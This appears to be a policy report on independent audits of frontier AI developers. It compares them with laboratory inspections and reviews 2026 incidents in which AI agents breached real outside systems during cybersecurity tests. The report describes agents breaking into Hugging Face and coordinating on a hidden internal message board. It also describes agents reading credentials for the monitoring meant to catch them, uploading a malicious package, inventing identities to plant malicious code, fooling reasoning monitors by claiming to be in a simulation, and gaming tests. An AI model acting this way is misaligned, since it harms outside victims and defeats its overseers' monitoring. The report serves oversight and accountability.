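None of this matches the access Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise, and Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot may satisfy the White House Accord but appears to retreat from Altman's stronger pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete follow-up assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

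### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents inside these companies act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Except where the report notes otherwise, none of the information redacted from it was important to METR's conclusions.

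Google also uses outside testers before release. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it announced that the UK AI Security Institute had received early access and that Apollo and other firms had independently assessed the model. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Musk were among the executives who publicly backed embedded assessors in September 2026, but Musk's xAI did not take part in METR's four-company pilot.

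No Chinese developer took part either. In China, a company generally needs a government security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. These assessments focus on illegal and politically sensitive content. Many Chinese developers also let anyone download their models, so outsiders can test them without permission. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in this way in 2025. But outsiders can learn little from a downloaded model about how the company trains, monitors or uses its models internally.

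### What assessors have published

Public findings come mostly from the companies that have been most willing to share information. METR lists ten publications between October 2025 and early November 2026 that each assess one developer's models, risk arguments or safeguards. Seven concern Anthropic and three OpenAI. Because the number of published findings about a company depends heavily on how much access it allows, a company with none isn't necessarily safer than one with several.

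METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose little danger. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that a model no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR first found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR published an updated review alongside the original, so readers can see that the review had an effect.

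METR disagreed with Anthropic again in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A test score can't settle this kind of judgement, and METR used a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data to make it.

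METR has also tested the systems that developers use to catch misbehaving agents. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research, had also found new vulnerabilities. These exercises resemble planting harmless faults to test an inspector. They show that the monitors can miss misbehaviour, but not how often.

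Other findings appear in the system cards that developers publish with new models. *Scheming research* lists Apollo Research's work for these cards, including July 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage. The embedded assessments at OpenAI have just begun, and Transluce's six weeks on site will run into January 2027.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow on January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary EU code of practice describes one way to meet those duties.

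| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Outside assessment | No duty, but large developers must disclose their use of it | No duty | Expected under the code for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
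| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who manage critical safety risks; large developers must have an anonymous internal channel | No special protection | General EU whistleblower law applies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them if they don't. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover but lets each developer choose most of the thresholds. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, California can enforce compliance with the framework but has little power over its adequacy.

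Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries aren't public, but they give the state some information about models that no customer has used.

California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer could fall outside the definition. By contrast, a pathogen laboratory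 must report a release even if nobody falls ill.

The EU code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Under the code, developers of the riskiest models should also use independent outside evaluators. A developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with the EU's AI Act.

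The Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. Of the powers in these three laws, this is the closest to an inspector's right to enter a laboratory, but it concerns the model and doesn't give the experts a general right to walk through the company's offices or interview its staff.

These laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied this. The dispute was about what the framework's wording meant, which shows why a law that enforces a company's own promises depends on how clearly the company writes them.

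### Proposed audit standards

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal, with four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. Higher levels require more access to non-public information and more attention to the company as a whole. The highest requires continuous checks that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditors. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier AI developers and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

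More than 100 researchers and other specialists signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about assessors' independence. Its conditions bar a developer from owning or governing its assessor, having other significant commercial business with it, or making payment depend on the findings. The assessor should have full editorial control and disclose the terms of its access. Developers should also embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

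Some current arrangements fit these conditions better than others. Transluce published its terms and will document them using the forum's standard, AEF-1, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. Accenture has had a large business partnership with Anthropic since 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on other significant business.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising each assessment around specific safety claims that the assessor tries to verify or disprove. Apollo's OpenAI pilot follows this approach, and one of the four claims it will test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An assessor could disprove this claim with a single clear transcript, but couldn't prove it by searching and finding nothing. If one transcript in 100,000 contained an attempt and the assessor checked 10,000 at random,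 the chance of seeing one would be about 10%. Automated searches can cover far more transcripts, but they find attempts only if the software recognises the behaviour.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for audits of this kind. Companies don't usually make standardised safety claims that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test because training taught it to game the test. In Cotra's view, assessors whose evidence stays private can't help the field develop better standards, because other researchers can't examine their reasoning. This is a strong argument against broad redactions but a weaker one against embedding assessors, who may collect the evidence that future standards need.

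Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns that access alone doesn't make evaluation results useful. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, according to EconoTimes.

Governments may play a larger role in these arrangements. Anthropic has set a target of December 15, 2026, for a proposal on how governments could support embedded assessors' funding, access and independence.

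### Why developers limit access

Developers give security as one reason for keeping information private, because some of it could help malicious users. Each assessor that holds a copy is also another target for theft. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

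Working on site reduces this risk because assessors can use the developer's laptops and leave the data on its systems. Security is therefore a good reason to control where assessors work and what they take away, but a weaker reason to withhold information from them.

Trade secrets are a reason to limit publication. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's November assessment were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Such information can be commercially valuable, and publishing it could also help less careful companies catch up. But a trade secret can also be a safety finding, because evidence about how fast AI is speeding up research is also evidence about how soon AI could become dangerous.

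Readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a secret or hides an embarrassment, but an assessor who has seen the original can help them judge. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy that Anthropic provided. METR assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the public reasons for them. The public still had to trust METR, but no longer had to rely only on Anthropic's word.

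Audits also require money, computing power and employees' time. Solaiman noted that testing a complete AI agent is expensive. A developer may also have to run models for the assessor and let its engineers answer questions. Charities and governments can cover an assessor's salaries so that the developer doesn't have to pay the assessor directly. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But charities and governments can't replace the developer's engineers, who know how its systems work and whom it also needs to build its next model.

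## How recent incidents at AI developers came to light

Between July and October 2026, four American AI developers and a British government institute confirmed that AI models had acted on real outside systems without permission. Most of the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a computer set up for the purpose and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers usually switch off some safeguards to learn what the model could do without them. For most of the incidents, the published accounts show who noticed them and how long afterward.

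### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system earlier that week. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. The models had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face noticed within about five days. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after its models had broken in.

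OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. From mid-May its agents used an internal system intended for another purpose as a message board, and on May 26 one agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and that staff traced it to the message board but decided the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the internal system. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the system and resumed the tests, and by July 8 the agents were online again.

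In about six weeks, OpenAI's staff saw signs of the same problem three times without recognising how serious it was. The company later explained that the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. As at Texas A&M and Dugway, some staff knew of a problem, but the information did not reach the people who could have stopped it. The discovery on July 20 came 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access.

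The test records also suggest that close monitoring would have been most useful on the 198 of 898 tasks (22%) that OpenAI's models had never solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion, although OpenAI worked this out only afterwards.

OpenAI's first disclosure was incomplete. A week later the company added that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. In its full technical report, published on August 26, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had read 956 stored secrets inside the company. These included credentials for its security monitoring tool, part of the system that was supposed to detect the agents.

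After the event, three outside assessors, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days working on OpenAI's premises, as described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report noted it. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, which excluded the warnings in May and June and the alarm on July 19. The public account of how OpenAI missed the warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings about the intrusion.

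### One faulty connection, four developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on July 23. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models' cybersecurity skills. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left a connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

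Anthropic told Irregular and the three organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30. It could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had detected the intrusion. In another part of the same episode, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. PyPI's automatic security removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. Apparently the removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic, which found the episode only when it searched its transcripts, the stored records of what its models had written and done.

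The three incidents came from 6 test runs out of the 141,006 that Anthropic searched. An assessor who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, so Anthropic had to rely on automated search. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and in the missed set it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Although Anthropic found this incident rather than METR, it might have stayed hidden if Anthropic had not been preparing for an outside review.

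Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search that catches only 70% of such incidents would still have about a one-in-four chance of finding all four again. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like, which would have made them easier to find than an unfamiliar one.

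Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. Those that examine a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI incident, which concerned Anthropic most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and these monitors treated the claim as true.

Pre-release tests also missed the problem, because none had combined a realistic setting with a task that had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. At that rate, even a few runs before release would probably have exposed the behaviour.

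Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It attributed the earlier mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Early disclosure lets victims and other developers act, but its account of the cause may need correcting.

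Irregular notified every affected developer in late July, according to its spokesperson in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). The developers then took very different lengths of time to inform the public. Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had broken into another company's system, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. By August 5, OpenAI had disclosed in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that a model in one of Irregular's tests had exploited a real website whose name matched a fictional target.

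Google took much longer to disclose its incidents. Its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May, and Google made no public statement when Irregular informed it in late July, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported the incidents on September 18, and Google then confirmed them. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew, and that Gemini had stopped in each case once it identified the target as real. Google has not said which Gemini model was involved, so outsiders can't check that account against a transcript.

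Irregular's tests caused intrusions at four developers from January onwards, and apparently none of the five companies noticed before late July. The later disclosures seem to trace back to one event, so they are not independent successes of monitoring. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its records, Anthropic alerted Irregular, and Irregular alerted the others. Without the Hugging Face intrusion, the faulty connection might have lasted much longer.

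These incidents occurred in tests by Irregular, an outside evaluator, and the testing did not detect them. According to CyberScoop, the company has since fixed the fault and plans to document its tests better and monitor their logs with tools that can handle an "extreme amount of data". It also defended giving models some internet access, arguing that real attackers use the internet and a test without it can be unrealistic.

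### A British test and its alarm

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

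The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI informed GitHub, which hosted the software project, and published its account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the publication date as August 4.

This was the fastest detection by any organisation running a test, but it depended partly on luck. AISI's general security monitoring flagged one agent's unusual network traffic. It might have missed an agent that did similar harm through ordinary traffic. AISI acknowledged that monitoring the tests themselves as they ran could have caught the behaviour sooner. It also admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for older models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved. It has since begun checking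 its past tests for similar behaviour.

### A false police tip and a paused training run

Later incidents involved much less serious actions. On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was treated as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. The police had no easy way to tell that an AI model had written the tip, so they depended on Anthropic to find the mistake.

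OpenAI had another incident in September, after tightening its controls. A research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. According to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. Such a pause is costly, so OpenAI seems to have treated a small breach much more seriously than the warnings in May and June.

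### Discoverers and delays

The table measures the delay to detection from the first known harmful action, and the delay to disclosure from detection to the first public statement.

| Incident | Who discovered it | Delay to detection | Delay to disclosure | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About 5 days at most; 9 days for OpenAI | A few days; 1 day for OpenAI | OpenAI locked the research model away, delayed training runs and strengthened isolation and monitoring |
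| Three Claude incidents, from April | Anthropic | Up to about 3 months | 6 days | Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests and later added monitors that block actions |
| Fourth Claude incident, January | Anthropic, preparing for METR's review | About 7 months | Up to about 6 weeks | Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts |
| Gemini incidents, May | Apparently Irregular | 2 to 3 months | About 7 weeks | Irregular changed its testing procedures |
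| Meta and OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | Apparently Irregular | Unclear | About a week | Irregular changed its testing procedures |
| Agents in AISI's test, July | AISI | 3 days | 7 days | AISI restricted internet access and began adding live monitoring |
| Claude's false police tip, July | Anthropic | About 2 months, including the report to police | Public on October 9 | Anthropic suspended live internet access in internal evaluations |
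| OpenAI research model, September | Apparently OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI paused training and removed live internet access |

Detecting an incident took days when a security system was monitoring the network, but months when someone had to search old transcripts. Anthropic did find a seven-month-old incident through those transcripts. Hugging Face is the only victim known to have raised the alarm about an intrusion into its own systems.

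No outside assessor discovered any of these incidents directly while examining a developer. AISI caught misbehaviour by two developers' models, but in a test it was running itself. This record is weak evidence about how well outside assessors detect problems, because none of the embedded arrangements of autumn 2026 had begun in July.

The delays in the table are probably shorter than the typical delay, because the table includes only incidents that someone has found. An incident from September 2026 that stayed hidden as long as the January one would not come to light until about April 2027. The record for recent months is therefore incomplete, as Canada's count of laboratory accidents was at its cut-off date. Most of these cases also involved outside systems, where other people could notice something wrong. Misbehaviour that stayed within a developer's own network would leave no outside victim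 to complain.

### Official reports and whistleblowers

Neither California nor the EU appears to have published a total of AI incident reports. California's SB 53 requires the state to publish anonymised yearly summaries of the reports it receives, beginning in 2027. The state's narrow definition of an incident may exclude most incidents like these, including the intrusion at Hugging Face. The EU code's duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches could cover more of them, but it is not publicly known whether any developer has reported these cases under it.

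Some American officials acted only after the companies had disclosed the incidents. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, about a month after the company's disclosure, and other states asked it to preserve documents. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and a duty to disclose what happens in tests of frontier models. Such a duty would have prohibited Google's seven weeks of silence.

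No whistleblower is publicly known to have revealed any of these incidents. The Google case may be an exception because a newspaper reported it before the company did, but it is unclear how the newspaper found out. Staff at OpenAI saw warning signs in May and June, but there is no public evidence that they took their concerns outside the company, or that they thought the signs serious enough to do so.

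### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents don't fill the gap, because they depend largely on news reports and company statements. They could not list any of the intrusions through Irregular's tests until the companies involved searched their records and someone made the results public.

The databases also record the same event inconsistently. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has two entries for Meta's case, both with AI-written summaries. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (OECD, 2026) states that no damage occurred, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (OECD, 2026) classes the event as harm to property. Anyone who added up the entries would count the incident twice, with different severities.

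The AI Incident Database, a separate project, groups three reports of the Meta case under a single incident in its entry *Muse Spark 1.1*. This avoids double counting, but the entry is dated August 5, when Meta confirmed the incident, and the intrusion must have happened earlier. If other entries are dated the same way, the database will show a surge of incidents in August and September 2026 that is partly a surge of disclosures. Accident reports from American laboratories rose after 2008 for a similar reason.

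The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had compiled a more specialised list of 44 cases in which major developers' agents misbehaved, such as by escaping from a test, fabricating results or defying what users wanted. The list shows that such behaviour extends beyond a few famous incidents, though 44 is a minimum. METR has called on developers to track these incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

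No published study appears to estimate what share of AI incidents these lists miss. Comparing two lists, as one would compare two teams of inspectors, would misleadingly make the record look nearly complete, because both draw on the same announcements and news stories and would overlap heavily. A developer could get a better estimate by having two teams search the same random sample of its transcripts with different methods, then publishing how many incidents each team found and how many both found.

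## Which inspection failures carry over to AI audits

A weakness of laboratory inspections carries over to AI audits only if its cause is also present there, however similar the two may be in other ways. In the table, "strong" means the cause is present in AI audits and little offsets it, "partial" means the cause is present but something reduces its effect, and "weak" means the cause is largely absent.

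| Inspection failure | AI counterpart | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Sites outside the register | Internal models; developers below legal thresholds | Strong |
| Visits too rare for short-lived faults | One-off tests before release | Strong for one-off tests, weak for a permanent assessor |
| Preparation for announced visits | Training a model to pass a known test | Partial |
| Reliance on self-reports | Incidents that only the developer knows about | Strong |
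| Self-inspection that skips whole subjects | Internal reviews with a narrow scope | Partial |
| Checking that a procedure exists, not that it works | Confirming that a company has a monitor or a policy | Partial |
| Inspectors who depend on those they inspect | Assessors who need the developer's permission | Strong |
| Sanctions seldom used | Assessors who can only publish; small or untested fines | Partial |
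| Confidential findings | Redacted reports | Strong |

### Models and developers outside the rules

Most releases reported to the Select Agent Program in 2024 came from organisations it does not routinely inspect, and the program did not cover the Reedley laboratory at all. AI oversight has similar limits. Pre-release tests do not cover models that a developer uses only internally, and California's main requirements for developers apply only above certain levels of computing power and revenue.

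Internal models are the larger gap. Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded assessors only partly close the gap. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers only one training run, the company's largest of its kind.

Developers below the thresholds are a smaller concern for now. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is harder to hide than a few freezers in a warehouse. But computing power is only a rough proxy for danger, and better training methods could let a developer build an equally capable model below the threshold. The select agent list has a similar defect. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the Select Agent Program's lessons for AI regulators, criticised the list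 for covering pathogens already known to be dangerous but not new ones that scientists could engineer.

### Short-lived faults

Most faults that last a few months begin and end between laboratory inspections. The problem is worse for AI audits because AI systems change faster than laboratories. Brundage and colleagues warned that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They also found that companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders the access to reassess them.

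An embedded assessor can be present when a fault occurs, but still has to recognise it. Suppose a developer leaves a monitor switched off for two weeks. An assessor who visits on one random day a year has a 2/52, or about 4%, chance of being there during those weeks, while one who is there all year has a 100% chance. The table multiplies this timing term by coverage and recognition. All its inputs are illustrative.

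| Assessor's presence | Coverage | Timing | Recognition | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day a year | 100% | 4% | 70% | 3% |
| One day a year | 100% | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| Six weeks | 100% | 15% | 70% | 11% |
| All year | 100% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| All year, with access to half the systems | 50% | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| All year | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

Constant presence raises the chance of detection from 3% to 70% if the assessor recognises the fault 70% of the time. If the assessor recognises it only 5% of the time, constant presence is barely better than one visit a year by someone who misses nothing. A six-week stay, the length of Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, overlaps with the fault only if the fault begins during the stay or in the two weeks before it.

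Extra days on site may help a poor observer little, because people often miss a fault for a reason that stays the same from day to day, such as never checking the monitor's settings. Dugway's inspectors missed the same fault visit after visit, and OpenAI's own staff, who were there every day, repeatedly failed to recognise how serious their agents' misbehaviour was. If each day instead gave an independent 5% chance of catching the fault, an assessor would catch it within ten working days about 40% of the time.

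### Preparation for a visit or a test

Some military laboratories cut back their select agent work during announced inspections, so inspectors saw less of the riskiest activity. An AI developer could also improve its practices just before an assessor arrives, for example by restoring controls that staff had relaxed.

When assessors test a model, however, it matters more whether the developer knows the questions than whether it knows the date. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggested that surprise visits may therefore be less useful for AI, since a model trained to pass a known test will pass it on any day. They recommended keeping test contents secret from developers and changing them often. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI which demonstrated that a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

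This inspection failure carries over only partly to AI audits. Developers have the same motive to prepare as laboratories, but surprise is not the main remedy. Other researchers can't check whether a secret test measures what it should, and an assessor who runs one on the developer's computers may reveal the questions to the developer.

### Incidents that only the developer knows about

The surveys in Kenya and Brazil found that laboratory workers leave many of the accidents they notice unreported. AI developers are also often the only ones who know about an incident, and they have reasons not to disclose it. Google, for example, did not disclose its Gemini incidents until a newspaper reported them.

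An assessor who can read a developer's records can check the developer's account against them, but current audits still rely heavily on trust. Brundage and colleagues designed an assurance level to withstand deception by the company, but it is not yet feasible. Some findings also depend on the company's cooperation, such as those Apollo bases on conversations with OpenAI's staff.

Legal reporting duties fill only part of the gap because California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Anonymous surveys like those in Kenya and Brazil, given to AI developers' staff, could help show how many incidents go unreported.

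### Subjects that internal reviews skip

No entity in HHS OIG's comparison had documented checks of every subject a self-inspection should cover, partly because the program had left the scope unclear. AI developers have even more freedom, because they largely decide which dangers their safety frameworks cover.

Brundage and colleagues compared company policies and laws across four kinds of risk. The policies of leading developers fully covered information security, but only partly covered misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The California and New York laws did not cover social harms.

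A review can also miss an important case within a subject it covers, as Anthropic's pre-release tests did before the incidents of July 2026. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out a broader scope for internal checks that includes the systems around a model (such as access controls and incident response) and the company's governance (such as board oversight and pre-release checks).

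The evidence that inspection failures carry over to AI audits is weaker than the evidence from laboratories, because nobody appears to have published both an internal and an outside review of the same AI developer for comparison. METR's assessment at OpenAI could provide a first comparison, since it will look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.

### Procedures that exist but may not work

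Dugway's inspectors never established whether its method for killing anthrax worked. An AI auditor can make the same mistake by confirming that a company monitors its agents but not testing whether the monitors work. Some of Anthropic's monitors failed when the company tried them on past incidents. California's law may encourage this mistake because it does more to make developers follow their safety frameworks than to ensure the frameworks are adequate.

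Auditors can test AI safeguards more easily than inspectors can test laboratory procedures. Checking whether a method kills anthrax requires live spores, a secure laboratory and time for any surviving spores to grow. An AI auditor can give a monitoring system harmless examples of misbehaviour and count how many it catches.

Brundage and colleagues recommend learning from penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a client's systems and look for small weaknesses that they can combine. METR's exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI took this approach. So this failure carries over only partly to AI audits, and it will carry over even less if such exercises become routine.

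### Assessors who need permission

In Gujarat, auditors whom the plants chose and paid failed to report most violations. METR avoids that pressure by refusing payment, but it still needs the developers' cooperation. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access to their models and tokens, the units developers use to measure and bill usage.

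METR has described how this dependence affects its work. In its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their non-public information, so readers can't tell whether another company started the process and left.

METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships influenced its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report.

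Dependence on the organization being inspected is a greater problem for assessors of AI developers than for Select Agent Program inspectors, who don't need a laboratory's goodwill to return the next year. OpenAI's protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for its embedded assessors can reduce personal conflicts of interest, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite.

### Little to fear from a bad finding

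The Select Agent Program can stop a laboratory's work but seldom does. Outside AI assessors have no such power, and the new AI laws are largely untested.

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer subject to the law's main duties. If the state always imposed the maximum but had only the 3% chance of detecting a two-week violation shown in the first row of the table above, the expected fine would be about $30,000. The EU sets its maximum fine as a share of worldwide revenue, so not every AI law has weak penalties.

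Publication can still put pressure on a company. Anthropic planned changes to one of its risk reports after METR criticized it, but Anthropic had invited the review and was willing to respond. Apollo Research warned that embedded assessments may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions.

### Findings that other developers never see

The military laboratories that produced inactivated anthrax shared little information, so they learned little from each other's mistakes. The same thing can happen in AI. The faulty connection in Irregular's tests affected four developers, and they learned of it only after OpenAI disclosed a different incident.

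Both fields have security reasons for confidentiality, but AI developers are also commercial rivals, which helps explain why Anthropic redacted so much evidence from METR's November assessment. Anthropic wants its assessors to understand its systems about as well as it does and to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. A conclusion without the details may reassure readers, but it does little to help another developer find the same fault in its own systems.

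Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with several full reports could warn other developers about a common fault. Assessors who work with more than one company could also check for that fault at each of them, as far as their confidentiality terms allow. METR is well placed to do this because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

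### Fewer sites, fuller records and repeatable tests

There are so few frontier AI developers that a permanent team at each one is affordable. METR has six people at Anthropic, whereas the Select Agent Program had about one inspector for every five registered entities in 2017. That is about 30 times as many people per site, although a frontier developer is much larger than most laboratories. With so few developers, though, an assessor who loses access to one loses a large part of the field, and anonymised findings may be easy to trace to a company.

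AI developers can also record nearly everything their models write and do. A worker's careless movement at a laboratory bench usually leaves no trace, but Anthropic found a seven-month-old incident by searching its transcripts. With reliable logs, an assessor who visits only occasionally can still find faults that ended long before the visit, which avoids much of the timing problem.

However, logs rarely capture conversations in which managers decide to ignore a warning. A search of the logs can also leave out some records, as Anthropic's first search did. And a misbehaving agent may be able to tamper with the monitoring. OpenAI's incident made this plausible, because agents read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

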